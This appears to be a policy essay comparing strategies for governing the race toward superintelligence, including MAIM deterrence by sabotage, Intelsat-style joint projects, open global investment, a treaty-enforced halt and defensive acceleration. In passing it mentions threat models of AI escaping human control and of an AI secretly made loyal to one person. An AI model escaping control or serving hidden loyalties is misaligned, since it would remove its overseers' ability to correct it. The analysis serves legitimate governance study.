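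Cutting the risk of catastrophe from a bid for dominance by 10 percentage points lowers the total risk by almost 7 points. The same improvement on the multipolar course lowers it by just over 3, because the author thinks a bid for dominance is twice as likely. Persuading the leader to change course would also lower the total risk, which would fall from 58 to 42 percent if the two courses swapped probabilities.

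The two survival rates matter more than the totals to a government choosing a course. On the author's figures, and counting catastrophe as worth nothing, a world dominated by its own side would have to be three times as good as a shared one to justify a bid for dominance. If such a bid avoided catastrophe half the time, one and a half times as good would be enough. Only one side could succeed, but an American who expects dominance to mean gentle democratic leadership and a Chinese official who expects it to mean national safety might both accept those odds.

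The author's categories also favour the multipolar course, because it includes a single international project and a winner who voluntarily gives up its power. The 3/4 is therefore not an estimate for rival blocs that go on competing. The dominance category covers a victory by any nation, including an authoritarian one, and the author thinks it could easily turn into a lasting dictatorship. Much of that 17 percent might therefore consist of outcomes that advocates of democratic primacy want to prevent.

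A government also would not necessarily get the better odds by choosing the multipolar course. Rivals are more likely to cooperate when progress is slow, inspection works and they already trust one another a little, and these conditions would make the technology safer whatever the rivals chose. If a government offered to cooperate without those conditions, its chances might be well below three in four.

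## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that doubts both its chances of winning a race and its rival's promises might turn to threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that threats could stop either side from winning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

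Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. The others could not trust it to hold back. They would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI.
3. They would rather risk a conflict than accept either outcome, and they could disrupt the project before it was finished.
4. The leading state would expect this, so it would not try for dominance in the first place.

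Today, deterrence by threat of sabotage would mean China threatening to disrupt an American project and the United States preferring slower progress to a war. If it worked, no state would dominate the others or have to obey a higher authority.

### A description and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this situation already exists and propose ways to make it safer. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the claim with the proposals. The distinction matters because states might well be able to sabotage each other's projects and still fail to keep the peace.

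The descriptive claim is easier to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories also guard their secrets badly, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when much less is at stake.

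The proposal aims to turn this vulnerability into something more predictable. Its main measures are:

- States set out an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe, so that early interference acts as a warning.
- They discuss which kinds of AI project they would not tolerate, and link their threats to those.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
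- They avoid fortifying their projects in ways that would alarm rivals.
- They let one another check where advanced chips are and what data centres are doing, eventually with help from AI.

A state that leaves its most valuable project exposed to sabotage takes a similar risk to the one the superpowers took in 1972, when they limited their missile defences. But missile defence has only one purpose, while security at an AI laboratory also keeps out criminals and terrorists. If a rival government can easily break into a laboratory, it may be easy for them to break into too.

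For MAIM to keep the peace, rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project, agree roughly on what counts as dangerous, and disrupt the project in time without causing a war. Critics have raised doubts about all of these conditions.

### Acting before an attack

Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anybody, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to disarm the other.

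Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They doubt that AI has any of them to the same degree. The table lists their doubts alongside the replies.

| What helps nuclear deterrence | Doubts of Wildeford and Delaney about AI | Replies of Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is a clear line | Progress comes in small steps | Fully automated AI research can serve as a line |
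| Each side can see an attack coming | A state may hide its project, or rivals may misjudge it | Inspections would help |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI attacks may be hard to trace | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| The means of retaliation survive | This is unclear | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild | Today's projects are very vulnerable |
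| Owners keep control of their weapons | People may lose control of AI | This gives even a state's allies reason to worry |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few people know about MAIM | Security officials will see the stakes, and norms will adapt |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that retaliation and tracing matter much less to a state that wants to stop a project than to one that wants to punish an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China or the United States, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

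A threat to stop a project is also a weaker deterrent than a threat to destroy a country. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. So a state might as well try to complete the project.

An example with invented numbers shows how effective sabotage would have to be to deter a state. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, an attempt to build it costs 10, holding back is worth 0, and attempts succeed unless rivals stop them. The attempt is worth making if it has more than a 10 percent chance of success, so rivals must stop at least 90 percent of attempts. If they detect 90 percent of attempts and stop 90 percent of those, they stop only 81 percent overall. The attempt then has an expected value of 19 − 10 = 9, so the state goes ahead.

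If successful sabotage also destroys other things worth 20 to the state, such as part of its ordinary AI industry, attempting the project is worth 9 − 0.81 × 20, or about −7, and the state holds back. So rivals may have to threaten more than the dangerous project itself, but the more they threaten to destroy, the closer sabotage comes to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it refused every request for talks and inspections, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This is reasonable, but the race would still continue, though more slowly, and the rivals would still have to decide at the end whether to attack.

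### False alarms

A government that plans to act before an attack needs very good information. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why it may not have it:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors.
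- A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, work on advanced AI, and a government would have to watch them all.
- Spying is itself provocative, and the spies who monitor a project could also steal its secrets to speed up their own country's work.

A state might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it was.

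Even good monitoring would produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a government watches 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 20 are real bids. If its monitoring catches 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other projects, it will produce 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about 27 percent of the alarms will be true.

| Projects that are real bids | Real bids caught | Other projects wrongly flagged | Alarms that are true |
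|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 3% |

Catching every real bid would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the much larger number of harmless projects. Checking each alarm a second time would help more. If the second check were independent and as accurate as the first, about 87 percent of the alarms that passed both would be true. But the government would then miss 19 percent of real bids instead of 10 percent, and it might not have time for a second check.

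A government might attack even if it thought an alarm was probably false. Suppose an attack always works and has the same consequences for the attacker whether the alarm is true or not. If the alarm has a 27 percent chance of being true, attacking is the better choice when domination would be at least 3.7 times as bad as those consequences. Leaders who thought domination would mean the end of their state could easily believe that it would be. Arnold describes how such fears could reinforce each other, with each side trying to attack first because it suspects the other is about to attack.

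Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause early or mistaken attacks, but say that this danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack without any doctrine, but a government that had adopted MAIM would have prepared the attack in advance and would regard it as legitimate. Its officers might therefore hesitate less than Petrov did in 1983, when he doubted his computer's warning of a missile attack.

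Inspections are the best answer to the problem, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. A state with a harmless project would have a good reason to prove it. Yet inspectors would learn where the project was and how to disrupt it. A similar difficulty helped defeat the plan for joint control of atomic energy in 1946.

### Where the line is

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing a line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This process might cause an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from present research, in which AI assists people.

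Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months or years. If it is faster, they say, states could agree on an earlier line with a wider margin, provided they had inspections to enforce it.

They also say that a line does not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. But blacking out another country's cities is an unusual act for a government, whereas AI companies automate a little more of their research all the time. A satellite or a spy could not easily detect that a laboratory had gone from automating 90 percent of its research to automating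 95 percent.

Mazarr thinks no single moment will justify an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, MAIM has no clear trigger, but it is also less necessary, because rivals would have time to catch up. If an intelligence explosion is possible, the trigger may be clearer, but states will have less time to act on it.

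### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Some of the doubts about sabotage are practical. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a victim could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Mazarr says he and his RAND colleagues concluded that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

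Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that a project would lose ground to its competitors if it stopped to protect itself. Part of this disagreement is about the goal of sabotage, since delaying one project would be much easier than destroying a country's AI industry, which would be very hard. A six-month delay would nearly close a seven-month gap, which is about the average between Chinese and American models in recent years. The rival would then be close behind the leader and might become the next target.

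The threat of sabotage must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could encourage this view by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its projects and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. In a comment under their essay, one defender of MAIM admitted that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible but destabilising way to escape it.

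The state building an AI and the state sabotaging it might each see itself as defending the peace. Most governments today treat training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja want to change that view, arguing that trying to gain complete power over other states is aggression and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as officials understand the danger, as it did with the nuclear stand-off, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

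Data centres have already become military targets. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* notes that Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, so the attack is weak evidence of whether a government would strike a nuclear power in peacetime.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study which conditions would push a state towards a preventive attack. In another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they find that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

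MAIM's threat of sabotage is believable only if leaders think, roughly, that superintelligence would be decisive, because nobody would risk a war to stop an ordinary commercial product. Persuading them of this makes the threat more credible but also makes a preventive attack more likely, which is a serious difficulty for MAIM. Import AI describes a similar trap for people who advise governments about AI. Most people would think it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but the newsletter does not treat that as a complete answer.

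### Whether the balance could last

Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium because too many actors would be involved, leaders would misread one another, and a superintelligence would escape any balance people had built around it.

The claim is too strong. In the example with invented numbers, the leading state held back when sabotage was reliable and damaging enough, and neither side could then do better by changing its choice. Accumulating risks that both sides share, such as loss of control, might also make restraint more attractive, as Root found in his models. But the balance would depend on facts that can change quickly, and it might disappear if developers learned to train advanced AI with fewer chips or if a state learned to hide or protect its project.

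Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that they could verify more reliably. In terms of durability, MAIM is therefore at best a temporary measure, and its success depends on what arrangement states build while it lasts.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would keep up its own progress so that neither fell far behind. Each would also disperse, hide and protect its data centres, and prepare its society for cyberattacks and other harm from AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making a country's AI resources more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

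This plan has an advantage, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic over a false alarm. But protection helps an aggressive project as much as a peaceful one. Rivals can tolerate this if progress is gradual, but if one project might suddenly pull ahead, they will see a hidden and fortified data centre as a reason to act before it is too late. The choice between the two plans therefore depends mostly on how fast AI will improve, and nobody can yet be sure of that.

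### More than two states

Most writers on MAIM imagine a contest between the United States and China. A proposed extension, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would combine MAIM with ideas from earlier plans for central international control. There are good reasons to include other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading AI projects or stealing their models.

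The effect of having more states watch depends on how they decide to attack. Suppose five states watch the same 1,000 projects, each with the accuracy in the earlier example, and make their mistakes independently. If any one of them may attack on its own alarm, about 23 percent of harmless projects will set off at least one alarm, and only about 8 percent of flagged projects will be real bids. If they attack only when at least three agree, about 95 percent of the projects they attack will be real bids, and they will miss fewer than 1 percent of the real ones.

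Real states would not make independent mistakes, since the same false report could mislead all five. They also could not easily make one another wait, because a state that feared for its survival would probably act alone if it could, whatever it had promised. Still, the calculation suggests that MAIM would be more dangerous if more states could each decide to attack on their own, and that requiring them to agree could make it safer.

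### What governments have done

Some American analysts have moved closer to the idea of stopping a rival by force. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the American government run an exercise to work out when and how it might step in to prevent China from building AGI. The report considers cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. It also says that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. This weakens the case for an attack.

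China's state-run Global Times responded with a commentary, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, that compared such talk to terrorism and warned that both countries were nuclear powers. Neither the commentary nor the CNAS report was a statement of its country's policy.

MAIM, which CNAS was not proposing, would require the United States to accept that China could disrupt American projects too. Neither government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected that bargain by early December 2026. The incident channel they announced in September could carry a warning about a dangerous project, but their published results do not specify which projects would be intolerable or how either side might respond to them. Mazarr sees little sign so far that either country thinks in these terms. American officials expect to stay ahead, and he reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe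 a gradual contest without a moment of decisive defeat.

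## Proposals for joint control and for spreading control widely

A threat of sabotage can delay an AI project, but it doesn't settle who may build advanced AI or on what terms. Governments could build it together, or agree not to build it until they know how to control it. They could also let many developers have it and focus on defence, hoping that nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

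### How an AI project could become a government

Forethought argues that an intelligence explosion could turn the first AGI project into a world government, because the people who ran the project would control the AGI. Somebody has to decide what the AGI will obey when its instructions conflict or need changing, and by default that will be the project's governing board. The board then also controls the more capable systems that the AGI helps to build. If those systems become superintelligent before anyone else can respond, the board can decide what happens to the rest of the world, including whether to give its power away.

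On this view, the voting rules of a research project's board could end up determining how the world is governed. The argument depends on people being able to make an AGI obey them, since otherwise the board's rules would hardly matter.

Forethought draws some weakly held conclusions. The first AGI project should be:

- led by governments, because nobody designed company rules for political power, and a private AGI might answer only to a chief executive
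- run by several governments, which could resist if one of them turned authoritarian
- run by democracies, since the United States would probably not give up enough power for a project of all countries
- interim, with a date for renegotiating its rules
- governed by fixed votes that are weighted by country
- generous to outsiders, with large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty

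Forethought proposes giving countries fixed, weighted votes. The votes would be fixed because a country with AGI might increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the others. They would be weighted because one vote per country would give each of about a hundred small countries at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change.

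The proposal's case for leaving most countries out rests partly on a comparison of how many people would be represented. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while moving from there to all eight billion is only an 80-fold increase. This is a fair way to show how bad a dictatorship would be, but it will not reassure the 7.9 billion people who would be left out.

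Forethought says only that these features become more desirable if one takes the possibility of a world government seriously, not that they are best overall. The introduction to *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) adds that most of this work is unfinished and that Forethought does not plan to continue it.

### What the Intelsat votes did

Forethought's main precedent for joint control is Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States could have built a satellite network alone but chose to share one to win influence in poorer countries. It negotiated first with a small group of allies. They signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the founding law, and the system covered the world by 1969.

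Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 percent, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, and the Europeans had about 31.4 percent. Important decisions required the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could not supply all of these, so at least 4 points had to come from Europe.

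But if the members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell by four points to 8.5, exactly what those three countries had together. A united Europe could therefore delay a contract for two months but could not stop it. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent. American officials had expected this loss of influence and accepted it because they cared most about the early decisions and thought their technical lead would shrink. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to honour a promise to renegotiate, so the interim clause is least reliable after an intelligence explosion, when the other members would need it most.

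### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty. The treaty's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely.

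The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission for any other run above 10²⁷ operations. With a large lead over any rival, the project could slow down at dangerous moments.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be for countries that keep the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies that buy shares would get none. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's basic goals or releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

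The draft treaty leaves out the founders' consent. This could matter a great deal, because if companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, more than two-thirds.

| Rule | American share of votes | Whose support the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964, important decisions | 60.1% | Members with 12.5%, including some Europeans |
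| The same after 60 days, on some matters | 60.1% | Members with 8.5%, possibly no Europeans |
| Intelsat, 1973 | At most 40% | Others, even for a simple majority |
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decisions | 52% | Nobody |
| Intelsat for AGI, major decisions | 52% | Members with 14.7%, including at least five founders |
| Draft treaty, if companies own 23% and only voting shares count | 67.5% | Nobody |

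The draft also treats enforcement as a major decision. The other members can never reach two-thirds without the United States, so they could not vote to punish it.

Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the computers would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model. These measures would make a seizure harder, but a government whose soldiers surround a data centre can try to disable its kill switch. Whoever controls the place where the model runs also has a chance to copy it.

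### One Western project or several

A joint project would replace several competing companies. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought earlier doubted whether that would be wise, comparing how one project and several would affect racing, security and concentration of power.

Under a single project, Western companies would stop racing one another, though teams inside the project might still compete. China might respond by combining its own companies, so its race with the United States could get faster or slower. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help in protecting them, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

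Centralising would more clearly concentrate power. With no rival laboratory, few outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly made the AI loyal to one person. The project would also be closer to the president and have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Forethought concludes, mainly for these reasons, that centralising is probably harmful, but that it is a mistake to be confident either way.

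The later plan replaces rival companies with other governments as the main check on the project. Those governments are a weaker check on everyday work because they have no say in ordinary decisions.

If several companies remain, a regulator could limit the leader's advantage. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power. The rivals would then never be more than a factor of ten behind.

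### A company that anyone can buy into

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting one or more companies build AGI while people and governments worldwide buy their shares. A single foreign country might own up to 20 percent. The host government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies and could stop an unsafe product, but would promise not to nationalise them.

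The plan relies on old and familiar law. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own part of the project, so they would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure or sabotage. Bostrom also thinks the plan is fairer than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the country. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and would be 0.96 for a project that belonged equally to all Americans.

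That comparison covers ownership, but votes can be far more concentrated than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote and a class C share has 1,000. If the public held a million class A shares and founders held 1,000 class C shares, the founders would have half of the votes while owning only 0.1 percent of the company. In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader objected that the plan seems to legitimise extra influence for founders and early investors.

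Bostrom accepts that China would probably continue its own projects even if it owned American shares. To discourage the host country from seizing the company, he suggests using computers that run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. Shutting the project down would then take a large group of countries. Shareholders are safest while courts are stronger than companies, which might no longer be the case if a company gained a decisive strategic advantage.

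### Public laboratories and a ban

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, favours a network of publicly overseen laboratories in several countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) reports that he has also called for a "humanity defense organization" to manage dangerous AI. If someone took over one laboratory in the network, the others would have the skill to notice and perhaps the means to resist. But each laboratory is another place from which a model could leak.

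The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that might last decades, under a council led by the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years, so the halt would have to cover everyone.

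The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, 16 chips could do in five years what about 3,900 can do today, and in ten years what almost a million can do today. Without a ban on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

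The table compares the designs, with some of the details for Bengio's network inferred from its general form.

| Design | Who decides | Who enforces | What leaving would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States alone, except on major decisions | Members, through chips and trade | The draft has no withdrawal procedure. A country that then trained large models would lose its AI trade |
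| Several regulated companies | Company boards, within national law | National regulators | A company could close or move abroad |
| Bostrom's open investment | Boards and shareholders, within the host's law | The host government and courts | An investor sells its shares |
| Bengio's network | Several publicly overseen laboratories | The public bodies that oversee them | A country could take its laboratory and knowledge with it |
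| Scher and colleagues' halt | A council led by the United States and China | Member states, with sanctions first and disruption of projects if necessary | A country would lose its right to advanced chips and could face measures against any attempt to build superintelligence |

### What inspectors could check

The halt needs the most verification. Inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones and tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nobody has a full list of existing chips, so Scher and colleagues would use intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers to find them.

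In late 2025, methods for checking chips from a distance were at an early stage, so the plan begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access. Checking compliance with the research ban would mean interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These methods could work, but no country has accepted them on the scale required. The halt also has to start before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of improving AI, because after that inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models.

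An Intelsat for AGI would need chip tracking similar to the halt's, but it would require permission only above a threshold a thousand times higher than the one at which the halt bans training, and larger runs are easier to find. Inspectors would also have to confirm that a permitted model cannot do much AI research, which is harder. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate that ability from useful ones.

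Bostrom's plan can use existing accounts, share registers and company law. These show who owns a company but little about what its AI can do. To find that out, his plan, Bengio's network and a group of regulated companies would all need outside experts inside the laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit some, but an inspector invited by a company has less power than one sent under a treaty.

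### Many developers and stronger defence

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive acceleration" as an alternative to both rushing ahead and handing control to one authority. It means speeding up the technologies that protect people, preferably those that do not depend on a central power. Better indoor air, for example, would slow many epidemics, whoever started them, and more secure software would protect its users against governments as well as criminals.

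*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, similarly argues that a mistake by a single AI authority could affect everyone, that ruthless people would compete to run the authority, and that fewer outsiders would look for flaws in its systems. It claims only that a world with many AI developers deserves more study, and it accepts that such a world could be unstable.

One of its examples is seL4, the small core of an operating system. On a computer that runs seL4, each part of the system can reach only the memory and functions it needs, and mathematicians have proved that the core keeps the parts separate. An attacker who breaks into one part therefore does not gain access to the rest. The essay proposes applying the same principle to institutions and AI systems, with many specialised AIs in place of one that can do everything.

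The main objection to wide access is that it also spreads the means of attack. As a hypothetical example, if people attempted ten catastrophic attacks a year and defences stopped 90 percent of them, one would succeed. If wider access raised the number of attempts to 1,000, defences would have to stop 99.9 percent to keep the damage the same.

Defenders of wide access reply that more people would also find and repair weaknesses. This is plausible for software, where one person's repair can protect everyone within days, but much less so for a new virus, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have better tools for a while before anyone has secured power grids and hospitals. A sensible version of defensive acceleration would share most AI widely, but somebody would have to enforce restrictions on the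 few abilities, such as designing pathogens, that help attackers far more than defenders.

A reader of the Foresight essay points out that having several leading AIs raises both the chance that at least one is safe and the chance that at least one is dangerous. If each of five AIs has an independent 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of at least one safe AI is 99.97 percent, and the chance of at least one dangerous AI is 67 percent. People might help a safe AI defeat a dangerous one, but only if the dangerous one had not already done irreparable harm.

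### Judging the designs

| Design | Peace | Durability | Technical safety | Freedom from domination | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Poor if China stays out and feels threatened | Depends on the leader keeping its promises | Time to slow down, but one project's error affects everyone | Weak | The American government or the hired company |
| Several regulated companies | No clear effect on the race with China | Lasts while no company gets far ahead | Companies cut corners but also check one another | Fairly good | The leading company or its regulator |
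| Bostrom's open investment | Slightly better, if rivals buy shares | Lasts while the law can bind the company | Depends on the host's rules | Fair, if votes are spread widely | Founders or the host government |
| Bengio's network | Good, if rivals take part | Weak if members can leave with what they learned | Careful work, but more places for leaks | Good while the laboratories stay independent | The governments that host them |
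| Scher and colleagues' halt | Good between members, with a risk of force against violators | Weakens if research continues in secret | Best against superintelligence | Mixed | The two states that lead the council |
| Wide access and defence | No single prize to fight over, but more possible attackers | Ends if someone pulls far ahead | Worst where attack is easier than defence | Best at first | Whoever owns the most computing power |

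Peace depends heavily on how countries outside an agreement see it. Forethought expects some of them to consider stealing the AI, cutting corners to catch up or attacking data centres if they fear a world government. It proposes offering them cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. They would receive the profits, but they would have to trust the project to keep its promise when it might soon be able to break it without risk.

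The halt raises the opposite worry, that governments could dominate, because it gives them more power to watch researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that not halting would be worse, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and supervision by several countries. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners, but if neither is true, the world would have accepted surveillance to prevent a dictatorship that was not imminent.

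Forethought also mentions a compromise in which many companies develop AI but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The body would have no AI of its own, so capturing it would be less valuable than capturing a single project. But an official who could refuse every company except one might still choose the winner.
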